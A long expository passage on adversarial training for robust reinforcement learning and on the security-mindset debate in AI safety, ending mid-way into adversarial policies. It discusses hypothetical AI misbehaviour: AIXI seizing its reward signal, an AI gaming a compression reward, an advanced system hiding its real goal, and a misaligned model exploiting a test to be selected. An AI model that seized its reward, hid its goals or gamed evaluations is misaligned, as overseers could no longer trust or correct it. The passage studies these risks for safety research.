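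These sweeps are the paper's best evidence that practice against pushes prepares a policy for other kinds of error, because the adversary had never changed mass or friction. The argument about imaginary pushes can't fully explain the Hopper result. A heavier torso acts like a force on the torso, but the adversary could push only the foot, so some of the benefit must have come from a more cautious way of moving rather than from direct practice. The sweeps used preset values, with no adversary searching for the worst one.

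Pinto and colleagues also searched for weaknesses by holding each finished protagonist fixed and training a new adversary against it. The adversarially trained policies again did better than the ordinary ones. This test guards against the possibility that the protagonist merely learned to beat a weak training partner. But the new adversary used the same kind of disturbance as the old one, so the test could not expose weaknesses to other kinds.

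Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) repeated this test in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* with adversaries trained from ten different random starts. Their results for the 2017 method are less encouraging. The rewards below are normalized, and higher is better.

| Task, with a newly trained adversary | Ordinary training | One adversary (2017 method) | Group of adversaries |
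|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The 2017 method helped on Hopper, but on the other two tasks the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Dong and colleagues suggest that a single adversary improves its attack in small steps and can get stuck on a mediocre one. The protagonist then prepares for an attack far from the worst possible.

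Their own method, in the last column, trains a group of adversaries. In each round it measures how much damage each one does, updates only the most damaging few, and trains the protagonist against those. Using a group makes it easier to find a highly damaging adversary. If a randomly chosen adversary has a 5% chance of being nearly as damaging as the worst one, 59 independent choices give about a 95% chance of including at least one such adversary. In principle, one perfect adversary would do as well as the whole group, because both have the same worst case.

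None of these tests used a physical robot. Pinto and colleagues tested only the move from one simulator setting to another.

### Why the force has a cap

According to Pinto and colleagues, strong pushes can make learning unstable even when the task is still possible, because the protagonist encounters almost nothing but extreme situations. Lee and Lee describe a related problem, in which the adversary learns faster than the protagonist and its pushes dominate training before the protagonist has learned the task.

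Suppose the cart's motor can push with a force of at most 1, so $|u| \le 1$, and the cart starts at a distance of 3.

If the adversary's force is at most 0.6, the motor can always overcome it. Even when the adversary pushes the cart 0.6 away from the target, the motor pushes it back by 1, so the distance shrinks by 0.4 per step. If the protagonist can feel each push before it responds, the cart reaches the target in eight steps, with distances of 3, 2.6, 2.2, 1.8, 1.4, 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. If both players choose at the same moment, as in the 2017 method, the cart gets to within 0.6 in six steps. The protagonist cannot guarantee getting any closer, because it has to choose its force without knowing the adversary's next push.

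If the adversary's force can reach 1.2, the motor is too weak to resist it. The adversary pushes away from the target at full strength, and the distance to the target grows by at least 0.2 per step whatever the protagonist does. If an episode ends when that distance exceeds 4, even the best policy fails on the sixth step. The protagonist never gets near the target in training, so it cannot learn what to do there.

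Training can work only if the designer caps the adversary's force below 1, the strength of the cart's own motor, however strong the wind is where the cart will run. The cap depends on what the protagonist can withstand, and an opponent outside the simulator isn't bound by it. If gusts reach 1.2, no training method will help, and the cart needs a stronger motor.

A cap can also be too high even when the task is still possible. Dong and colleagues give the example of a helicopter controller that trains against physically impossible conditions and has to give up performance in the conditions it will actually meet to improve its worst case. They reduce this effect by training on the average over the few most damaging adversaries instead of the single worst.

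The limits can also be based on measurements of the real system. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, trained a controller to keep a small uncrewed airplane on a set path. Their adversary alters the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and turning moments on the airplane. The researchers used flight data to limit both the size of each alteration and how much it can change from one 0.04-second step to the next. The second limit prevents the adversary from reversing the air's behavior from one instant to the next.

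In a detailed flight simulator with wind and sensor noise, the adversarially trained controller was more robust than one trained on random changes to the same model. Limits of this kind describe the errors an engineer should expect from an imperfect model of the airplane, but not the actions of a person who wants the airplane to crash, because flight data contain no record of what such a person would do.

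### Rewarding damage relative to force

A cap limits the largest push, but the adversary still has every reason to push as hard as the cap allows. Lee and Lee return to the ratio from H-infinity control to change that incentive. Their protagonist tries to minimize, and their adversary to maximize,

$$\frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \|w_k\|^2\right]}$$

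The numerator is the total cost $c$ of the protagonist's errors, and the denominator is the adversary's total squared force. Both totals discount later steps by the factor $\gamma$.

Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it benefits the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. An ordinary adversary would double its pushes for any increase in cost. The new adversary therefore tends to look for well-timed pushes instead of large ones. The protagonist's training barely changes, because against a fixed adversary the policy that minimizes the ratio also minimizes the cost.

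Lee and Lee say that their method does not inherit the guarantee of H-infinity control. The H-infinity norm covers the worst case over all possible disturbances, while their ratio covers only the disturbances that one trained adversary produces. They also kept a hard cap on the adversary's force.

Their experiments are useful because some of them apply forces above that cap. They trained each method 20 times, then removed the adversary and applied a constant sideways force. In the harder task, where a cart balances two poles joined end to end, the adversary's force in training was at most 5.

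| Constant force in the test | Cost, 2017 method | Cost, ratio method | Falls, ratio method | Falls, all other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (within the cap) | 5.13 | 2.63 | 8% | 54–100% |
| 6 (beyond the cap) | 8.01 | 7.29 | 78% | 87–100% |

The ratio method's advantage was large when the force was within the cap and nearly disappeared above it. At a force of 6, the difference in cost between the two methods was only marginally significant, and the agent fell in most episodes under every method. A constant force is also an easy test, because an adversary that timed its pushes would presumably have done more damage.

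With a single pole and a training cap of 2.5, the ratio method did worse. At a constant force of 6, its cost was 34.1, compared with 28.5 for the 2017 method and 28.8 for ordinary training without disturbances. Neither kind of adversarial training gave useful protection against forces above the cap on this task.

The same experiments show how much protection depends on the kind of disturbance. With a single pole, domain randomization over masses gave the lowest cost at the worst combination of masses, 11.8 compared with 19.4 for ordinary training, but its cost under the sideways force was 53.6, almost twice that of ordinary training. The 2017 method did no better than ordinary training at the worst combination of masses, with a cost of 21.9. This weakens the earlier finding that training against pushes also helps with changed masses. Lee and Lee used a different learning algorithm and different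 costs, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that this kind of transfer varies by task and that engineers have to test for it.

### Adversaries that falsify observations

A limited adversary can also change what the policy perceives instead of acting on the robot's body. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, applied the alternating procedure to this case and called the result ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries. Similarly, a faulty satellite receiver doesn't move a car, but it can make the policy steer as if the car were somewhere else.

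At each step the adversary sees the true state $s$ and replaces it with a false one, $\hat{s}$, which must lie in the set

$$\mathcal{B}(s) = \{\hat{s} : |\hat{s}_i - s_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

The adversary can change every number in the observation by up to $\epsilon$. This budget applies to each step separately, so the adversary can use all of it at every step of the episode.

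Zhang and colleagues use the fact that finding the most damaging adversary for a fixed protagonist is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the protagonist's reward. The adversary does not need access to the internals of the protagonist's network, because it can learn from the protagonist's behavior alone.

Against a fixed adversary, the protagonist's problem is harder than usual because it can no longer observe the true state. Memory helps because a sequence of false readings looks implausible even when a single one might look plausible. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a small grid world, where the adversary could shift the protagonist's apparent position by one square. Under this attack, a policy that normally walked straight to its goal kept stepping into a trap. The policy was a table rather than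 a neural network, so the failure did not come from neural networks' well-known sensitivity to small input changes. A policy with a memory of eight internal states avoided almost all of the damage.

Robustness within the budget promises the inner minimum of the minimax problem, taken over the set $N_\epsilon$ of all adversaries that stay within the budget. If $J(\mu, \nu)$ is the average total reward of protagonist $\mu$ when adversary $\nu$ falsifies its observations, the guaranteed reward is

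$$L(\mu) = \min_{\nu \in N_\epsilon} J(\mu, \nu)$$

The guarantee applies to an average, so single episodes can go much worse. It assumes that the robot, its surroundings and its task are the same as in the simulator. It does not cover errors even slightly larger than $\epsilon$, late readings, or pushes on the robot's body.

Here too, researchers have to estimate the minimum reward with a learned adversary instead of computing it exactly. Such a test gives only an upper limit on the guaranteed reward, and a better adversary may lower that limit. For a HalfCheetah policy from ordinary training, random noise within the budget reduced the average reward from 7117 to 5486. The strongest earlier attack reduced it to 489, and the new learned adversary reduced it to −660 by making the robot run backwards.

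Zhang and colleagues' best defense combined ATLA with a memory and a penalty on policies whose actions change sharply when the observation changes slightly. They trained 21 policies with each method and reported the one with median robustness. The attacked rewards below are the lowest from hundreds of adversaries. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot.

| Task | $\epsilon$ | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, strongest attack | Combined defense, no attack | Combined defense, strongest attack |
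|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 636 | 3291 | 1772 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 | 1086 | 3842 | 3239 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | −872 | 5359 | 3765 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | −660 | 6157 | 4806 |

The defense substantially increased reward under attack on every task, usually with a modest loss of reward when there was no attack. All three parts mattered. On Ant, ATLA with neither the memory nor the penalty scored only 33 under the strongest attack.

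Training against a weak adversary helped much less. Zhang and colleagues also tested an older method that trains on cruder false observations. Under the strongest attack, it scored 291 on Hopper and 733 on Walker2d, both lower than the scores from ordinary training. It did somewhat better than ordinary training on the other two tasks, but its rewards were close to zero or negative.

### Thousands of attackers inside the same budget

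Testing a defense against hundreds of adversaries may not be enough to find the worst one. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) tested each defense against 2,328 learned adversaries, while earlier tests usually used 30 to about 200. The adversaries came from three known methods and differed in their training settings, such as how fast they learned.

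These settings matter a great deal. Andam and colleagues trained 432 attackers with one method against each of six defenses and picked out the most damaging 5% for each defense, and the resulting lists had little in common. An attacker that badly damages one policy's performance may have little effect on another's, so a researcher who tunes a few attackers on one defense and reuses them on the next will overestimate how robust the second defense is.

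In the retest by Andam and colleagues, ATLA without the memory and the penalty earned 5400.8 on HalfCheetah when nothing interfered with its observations and 342.6 against the most damaging attacker. On Walker2d, its reward fell from 6132 to 222. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues had reported 2170 under attack on HalfCheetah for the same version with the same budget. Some of the gap between the two HalfCheetah results may come from differences in the software and the training, since Andam and colleagues wrote their own implementation of ATLA.

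Their own method estimates the worst case without training an adversary. For any observation, software can calculate limits on how far a false reading within the budget could shift the policy's output. The method uses these limits to estimate how likely each recorded action would have been under the most damaging false readings. It then reweights the recorded episodes, so that an episode counts double if the false readings would have made its actions twice as likely. The resulting policy kept 4111 of its 4781 reward on HalfCheetah, 1569 of 2600 on Hopper and 2155 of 4627 on Walker2d, the best worst-case rewards among the six defenses.

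*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), by the same researchers, treats robustness as a requirement. The engineer states how much reward the policy may lose under attack, for example 20%, and the algorithm puts more weight on robustness whenever the estimated loss exceeds that limit. One version kept 4802 of its 4983 reward on HalfCheetah against the same number of attackers. Another kept 4644 of 5585 on Walker2d. A stricter requirement did not always make the policy more robust. When the researchers lowered the permitted loss from 20% to 10%, one version's reward under one type of attack fell from 4680 to 888 on HalfCheetah.

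The paper also proves a limit on the loss, which shows how far theory is from these measurements. Let $D$ be the average distance between the policy's action probabilities with true readings and with the most damaging false ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $R$ is the largest possible reward for a single step, the loss in total discounted reward is at most

$$\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D$$

With a typical discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $20{,}000\,R\,D$. The total discounted reward cannot exceed $100R$, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most a tenth of that maximum only if $D$ is at most 0.0005. An attack that small could hardly change the policy's behavior. The bound can guide training, but the evidence that these policies are robust comes from how well they performed under attack.

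Each full set of attackers took about 1,382 hours of processor time for one defense on one task, all of it used to search one small space more thoroughly. For their main comparisons, Andam and colleagues used the same values of $\epsilon$ as earlier researchers so that the results would be comparable. Comparability is a good reason to choose a budget for a benchmark, but a budget chosen this way isn't based on how wrong a real sensor can be or what a real attacker can do to it.

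### When the attacker gains an ability

Two attackers with the same budget can differ in what they know. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) compared an attacker that follows a fixed plan with one that reacts to the protagonist's behavior.

The protagonist is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It faces five slot machines with different average payouts and has 500 turns to work out which is best. It learns from its record of past choices and payouts, without changing its parameters. The attacker can falsify 40% of the payouts the protagonist sees, and it incurs a penalty if its changes exceed a budget. The *fixed* attacker adds a set amount to each machine's apparent payout. The *adaptive* attacker is a second transformer that chooses each false payout after seeing what the protagonist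 has done so far.

The table shows the protagonist's regret, which is how much less it earned than it would have by always choosing the best machine. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over ten runs.

| Protagonist's training | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 61.6 ± 8.0 | 97.9 ± 18.6 | 12.1 ± 0.8 |
| Fixed attackers | 22.8 ± 1.6 | 88.1 ± 20.0 | 13.8 ± 1.2 |
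| Adaptive attackers | 38.0 ± 6.4 | 37.1 ± 6.6 | 21.3 ± 9.0 |

Protagonists trained against fixed attackers performed well against fixed attackers. In a separate experiment, they also performed well against fixed attackers that had trained to defeat other learning algorithms, with regrets between about 24 and 30. The protagonists had therefore learned something more general than how to beat their own training partners.

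Most of this protection disappeared when the attacker could react. The protagonist that practiced on the weaker attack had a regret of 88.1, slightly lower than the 97.9 of one with no adversarial training, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. Practicing on the stronger attack did help against the weaker one, cutting regret from 61.6 to 38.0, though it seems to have made the protagonist perform somewhat worse when there was no attack.

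Sasnauskas and colleagues recommend choosing training attackers to match the attacks an engineer expects. This works when the engineer can predict the attacker's abilities. Here the adaptive attacker had the same budget and falsified the same share of payouts as the fixed one, but its ability to watch and respond was enough to defeat a protagonist trained only against fixed attackers.

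## The adversary that security writers had in mind

In the slot-machine experiment, the researchers let one attacker watch the protagonist, and it defeated a protagonist trained against attackers that could not. Writers on computer security start from an opponent whose abilities nobody chose. The best-known attempt to apply their thinking to AI is *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the dialogue, a security professional named Coral explains to a philanthropist named Amber why secure software is so much harder to write than software that merely works. *AI safety mindset*, an article on the reference website Arbital, applies the same ideas to *AI alignment*, the problem of building AI systems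 that pursue what their designers intend.

### Random inputs and a deliberate search

Coral imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are $2^{8000}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{2400}$. Suppose that $10^{100}$ of them make the program misbehave. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but as a share of all inputs it is tiny:

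$$\frac{10^{100}}{10^{2400}} = 10^{-2300}$$

A computer that had tried a billion random inputs per second since the universe began, about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds ago, would have tried $4 \times 10^{26}$ inputs and had about a $4 \times 10^{-2274}$ chance of hitting at least one bad one. Neither random testing nor ordinary use would ever reveal the fault. An attacker who understands the program chooses inputs deliberately and may find a bad one.

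Rarity alone does not determine how hard something is to find. Arbital gives an example in which an attacker can find a 20-character password that protects a dangerous command. The builder puts the computer in a fortress behind a door with twelve keys, and proves mathematically that the program can only ever reply "Yep" or "Nope". But the program checks a guess one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. The attacker can try every possible first character, keep the one with the slowest rejection, and do the same for the next.

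If the password consists of lowercase letters, there are $26^{20}$ possibilities, about $2 \times 10^{28}$. At a billion guesses per second, trying them in random order would take about 300 billion years on average. The timing attack has to compare only 26 letters at each of 20 positions, or 520 candidates. Even timing each one a million times to average out random delays would take only 520 million guesses, or about half a second at the same speed.

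The attack works because the attacker can use the delay to confirm the first letter before finding the rest of the password. If every rejection took the same time, understanding the program would not give the attacker this shortcut. Hopper's adversary also learns from partial success, since a push that makes Hopper stumble lowers the reward a little, and the adversary can use that drop to choose which pushes to try next.

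Machine learning offers real examples of the contrast that Coral illustrates with invented numbers. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on an artificial, high-dimensional dataset, where a classifier made fewer than one error per hundred million random inputs, yet an adversary could still find errors reliably. Ian Goodfellow, who coauthored the paper, gives a starker example. A simple attack uses the classifier's gradients to compute one altered version of each image. These altered images have zero volume in the space of all images, so random sampling would never produce one, but most undefended classifiers get them wrong.

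### Selection without malice

Amber concludes that programmers are up against someone who may be cleverer than they are. Coral says this is almost right, but that optimization matters rather than the adversary. A clever attacker gains nothing against a program with no bad inputs. If a program does have bad inputs, any process that steers toward them will tend to reach them, whether or not anyone means harm.

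Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI chooses whatever actions lead to the highest reward signal. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. It would do this because it is defined to maximize the signal, not because of a malfunction or hostility.

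The same article considers AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that an AI rewarded for finding better ways to compress its sensory data would do science and make art. Such an AI could get much more reward by building devices that send it encrypted strings of zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key arrived and would then compress to almost nothing.

These arguments are about idealized agents, which by definition find the best possible action. They show that the highest-scoring behavior may be one the designer never considered. Whether training a neural network leads to such behavior is a separate question, which Yudkowsky's critics have discussed at length.

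### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

Yudkowsky splits the *security mindset*, a term he takes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, into two skills. The easier one, which he calls *ordinary paranoia*, is imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder one is looking for the assumptions a system's safety depends on and redesigning the system so that it needs fewer of them.

Coral's main example is a file of passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that an intruder will read the file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so it must also store the key, and an intruder may find that too.

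The programmer could use seven keys and hide them in seven places. If an intruder had an independent 10% chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But the chances are not independent, because one bug could let an intruder read the whole disk. If the chance of that is 1%, the chance of losing every key is at least 1%, however many keys the programmer adds.

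Coral's solution is to store a *one-way hash* of each password. A one-way hash is a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An intruder who reads the file finds nothing that the computer will accept as a password, so the programmer no longer has to assume that the file is unreadable. Protecting the file is still sensible as a second line of defense. Arbital adds a standard refinement called a *salt*. For the password "rainbow", the computer stores a random string such as "Q4bL" and the hash of "Q4bLrainbow". This makes a ready-made table of hashes for common passwords useless.

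Some assumptions remain, and Coral advises writing them down as facts that someone could check. "Nobody can guess the password" is not good enough, because it only restates what the programmer hopes. Coral replaces it with two statements. Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it about as hard to guess as a random choice among $2^{50}$ possibilities, and no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. Together these limit the chance of a correct guess to

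$$\frac{10^{12}}{2^{50}} \approx 0.0009$$

The limit of a trillion guesses also depends on other assumptions. In the MIRI dialogue, Coral lists these as at least one second between guesses on each connection, an attack lasting less than a month, and fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections. Thirty days at that rate allow about 780 billion guesses, just under the limit.

Stating the assumptions this way also makes it easier to notice that the one-second delay applies only to someone using the login screen. An intruder who has copied the file of hashes can test guesses on another machine. At a billion hashes per second, that machine would try all $2^{50}$ possibilities in 13 days. Hashing therefore protects the passwords in a stolen file only if they are much harder to guess than this, or if the hash is deliberately slow to compute.

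Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI system that improves itself overnight while its programmers are asleep. When someone told him that very fast improvement seemed unlikely, he replied that designers should not have to guess its speed. They should make the system pause after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, which is safe at any speed as long as the pause works.

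Arbital turns this into a general rule, the *Omni Test*, which asks whether an AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, its designers have built the wrong AI, even if it is too weak to do any harm yet. They are using computing power to run a search that will hurt them if it succeeds, and they should not run it even if they expect it to fail.

Hopper's adversary arguably fails this test, because only the limits on its abilities make it harmless, and Yudkowsky tells designers not to rely on such limits. But when a simulator accepts only one kind of force, that limit is much firmer than one based on a guess about how fast an AI will improve.

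### How "unbounded" the attacker is

It is tempting to call the security adversary unbounded, but cryptographers do limit its computing power, though not its strategy. Goldreich gives the exact form of this limit. Let $A$ be the attacker's program, which may make random choices, and let $n$ be the security parameter. A system is secure if, for every $A$ that runs in polynomial time and every positive polynomial $p$,

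$$\Pr[A \text{ breaks the system with parameter } n] < \frac{1}{p(n)}$$

for all large enough $n$. Cryptographers call a probability this small *negligible*. An attacker who repeats the attack any polynomial number of times still has only a negligible chance of success.

The word "every" has the same role here as the minimum in the minimax problem, but it covers all efficient programs, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

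Polynomial time is a convention, and *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* notes that the definitions would still make sense if "easy" meant linear time and "hard" meant quadratic time. A more basic objection to modeling attackers as programs is that human attackers use intuition, which may be impossible to program. *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a set of university notes, answers that modern systems are so complex that attackers have to automate their attacks anyway.

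Even Coral's best example would fail without some limit on computation, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could reverse any hash by trying every input. Hashing also relies on the existence of one-way functions, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, a famous open problem, so Goldreich can justify the assumption only by pointing out that hundreds or thousands of researchers believe it. Hashing replaces an assumption about one computer's disk with an assumption about mathematics. This is usually an improvement, because far more people have tried to refute the mathematical assumption than the one about the disk.

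Even a definition that covers every efficient program has to state how the attacker can interact with the system, and a real attacker may find another way. The builder on Arbital had a valid proof that the program could only answer "Yep" or "Nope", but the proof did not cover how long the answers took, which the timing attack exploited. A cryptographer's list of the ways an attacker can reach the system can therefore be incomplete, just as a list of pushes can.

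Writings on AI safety also describe an adversary with no limits. In the MIRI dialogue, Amber objects that it seems unreasonable to worry about an AI that discovers "cosmic powers in a millisecond". Coral uses this case to test a design and does not predict that it will happen. Arbital distinguishes security against a little brother, against a major government, and against a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any human. With great effort, people can protect their files well enough that a government has to send someone to break into their home instead of reading the files over the internet. According to the article, security against a superintelligence is unobtainable, and designers should never end up with such an opponent.

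The five threat-model questions therefore have different answers for a human attacker and for a hostile AI.

| Question | Hopper's adversary | Attacker of a computer system | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it want? | Low reward for Hopper | Something specific, such as money or a file | Whatever goal its training produced |
| What does it know? | The current state, plus what it learns by trial and error | How the system works, but not its keys | Possibly more than its designers |
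| What can it do? | Push the foot, up to a set force | Anything it can afford, including things nobody listed | Any action it can find, including deceiving people |
| Who moves last? | The two policies learn in turns | The attacker, who can study the finished design | The AI, which acts after its designers have trained it |
| How long does the contest last? | 500 rounds of training | As long as the system is worth attacking | As long as the AI is running |

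### Attackers that do not keep to the budget

Gilmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own field, machine learning. They reviewed defenses for image classifiers and similar systems, and found well over fifty papers in which the attacker works within a distance budget. They asked which real attackers have to obey such a limit, and divided attackers into five kinds by what they are free to submit.

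| Kind of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no human could detect | No compelling example found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems ordinary to a human | An innocent-sounding recording that gives orders to a voice assistant |
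| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam that has to deliver an advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports looking for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could detect, and not finding a convincing one. An attacker often benefits from being inconspicuous, but can make a bigger change if an inconspicuous one fails. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers do not mind if its edges are missing.

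Knocking over a stop sign fools any classifier, in any light and from any angle, and the wind sometimes knocks signs over too. Designers of self-driving cars therefore have to make them safe at intersections where a sign is missing. Such a car no longer depends on its classifier recognizing every sign, much as a computer that stores hashes no longer depends on keeping its files secret.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the strongest known defense for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, against attacks that ignore the budget. Many researchers had tried to break this defense within its budget, and none had succeeded. When Gilmer and colleagues changed pixels in the background and left the digits readable, the defense failed every time. A cruder attack, also outside the budget, drew a line across the image at a random angle. It used no information about the model's internals,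 but in the median case it caused an error within six tries.

A defense can also make a system easier to attack. Many of the defenses in the review increased the error rate on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who submits unaltered images and waits for a mistake. Suppose a defense adds $c$ to the error rate on ordinary inputs and removes $g$ from the error rate under attack. It reduces the total number of errors only if the share of inputs that come from attackers is greater than

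$$\frac{c}{c + g}$$

In one comparison the paper reproduces, this share was 7.1%, and the attackers had to be the kind the defense was meant for.

The paper explicitly exempts from its criticism both the large literature that treats learning as a minimax game and work on small perturbations with aims other than security, such as better performance on new data. Much of robust reinforcement learning falls under this exemption. Pinto and colleagues, for example, wanted a policy that could cope with a simulator's mistakes, such as unexpected friction, which involve no opponent trying to get around a cap on force. But the exemption depends on what researchers claim for a policy, not how they trained it. The criticism would apply to the same policy if its makers advertised it as protection against someone who falsifies a robot's sensor readings.

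### Whether training has an adversary

Few people dispute that a finished system on the internet has enemies. Yudkowsky claims, more controversially, that designers also need a security mindset when they train a powerful AI. Pope (2023) rejects this claim in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*.

Part of the objection is that machine learning does not behave like security engineering. Engineers can swap neighboring layers of a transformer with little loss of performance, or double a model's size without changing anything else. Cryptographic systems rarely tolerate such changes. For example, a salt is nearly useless if it is added after hashing a password instead of before. Pope concludes that intuitions from security are a poor guide to a field as strange as machine learning. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar but broader complaint in *Unfalsifiable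 stories of doom*, arguing that a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence.

Pope's more direct objection is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, will not change how it works in order to defeat an alignment technique. Attackers study a security measure and adapt to it, so one that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none. Because training does not adapt this way, Pope regards an alignment technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time as very close to a full solution.

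Pope accepts that a finished model faces adversaries, since users try to trick it into breaking its rules. But ChatGPT does not itself steer ordinary conversations toward inputs that would make it misbehave. Pope wrote this in 2023, before AI agents attacked real computer systems during tests in 2026. Humans are not perfectly robust either. Torture or starvation could probably make anyone act badly, but people with good values try to avoid such situations. Pope thinks it is much easier to build an AI that avoids dangerous inputs than one that withstands all of them.

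A badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, as Pope also accepts, but it does not exist yet, so it cannot interfere with the research meant to prevent it. Yudkowsky, too, wants to prevent such an AI rather than fight it. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes that an advanced AI should be designed so that it and its operators never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, its designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, rather than how to guard it. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard it is to build an AI that never comes into conflict with its operators, and whether building one takes the habits of a security engineer.

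*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to answer Pope's kind of objection without supposing that anyone is hostile. Designers rely on assumptions about what a system will learn, for instance that a program trained only to predict text will not learn to make long-term plans. If such an assumption is false, a more powerful learner is more likely to learn what the designers thought it would not. The post calls this situation adversarial because the designers would be better off with a weaker system.

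Its best example is a real experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly bred from groups of beetles that had few adults. Some groups became less fertile, as one might expect, and others took longer to mature, but some ate more of their eggs and larvae. This happened without an adversary. Wade had selected only for a low number of adults, and there were several ways to reach it.

The post describes a similar way training could go wrong. Suppose human graders reward an AI for writing code and penalize any security holes they notice. If the AI happens to write code with a hole they cannot see, it gets full marks, and training makes it more likely to write such code again.

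A commenter on the post objected that false assumptions can cause disasters in systems that understand nothing, such as nuclear reactors, and that an intelligent system might know an assumption was false and do nothing about it. The author's reply, that the assumptions in question are about the learning system itself, answers only part of the objection. A driver whose brakes are failing would also prefer a weaker engine, but that does not make the engine an adversary. The beetle experiment is more persuasive because it involved a process that kept whatever met the criterion, including methods nobody wanted.

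An older exchange in the comments on the Arbital article distinguishes two easily confused problems. In the first, designers train a system to pursue some goal and find that they dislike the result, as AIXI's creators would. In the second, they train it to pursue one goal and get a system that pursues another, one that happened to correlate with the first during training. One commenter thought that caution about the first problem was easy to defend, but that the article had not shown why the second resembled a security problem. Another participant replied that a sufficiently advanced system might hide its real goal. Fixing the flaws that designers know about would then prove little, just as a cipher is not secure merely because its inventor cannot break it.

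The first commenter also said that some approaches to alignment would fail just because they make AI systems a hundred times as expensive to run. The commenter suggested that it might be better to find practical approaches first and then examine them as a security engineer would, and guessed that this would also have been the right order in the early days of cryptography.

The value of Pope's 99% success rate depends on how developers choose which system to use. Suppose they train 100 systems and one turns out misaligned. If they pick at random, they have a 1% chance of choosing the misaligned one. If they pick the system with the highest score on some test, and the misaligned one scores highest because it has learned to exploit the test, they are certain to choose it. The technique still worked 99% of the time, and nobody attacked the developers. Yudkowsky is therefore right that selection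 can do the same damage as malice. But the example assumes that the misaligned system would get the highest score. Whether it would depends on the test and the training method, and can't be determined from the security argument.

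## Opponents limited only by the rules of the game

Hopper's adversary may only push the foot, up to a set force, while an intruder may try anything. A player in a game falls between the two. A Go player, for example, may place a stone on any point the rules allow, however odd the move looks, but may not tamper with the board. An *adversarial policy* is an opponent of this kind, trained only to beat one particular finished policy, the *victim*. It is limited by the rules of the game instead of a perturbation budget.

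*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) proposed this threat model because most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning altered the victim's observations directly, which a real opponent can rarely do. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival program's data feed, but cannot rewrite other people's orders.

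### Fixing the victim

When Pinto and colleagues trained Hopper, both policies kept changing in response to each other. An adversarial policy has an easier problem, because its victim never changes. If the victim follows policy $\mu$, the chance that the attacker's action $b$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ is

$$T_\mu(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_{a \in A} \mu(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

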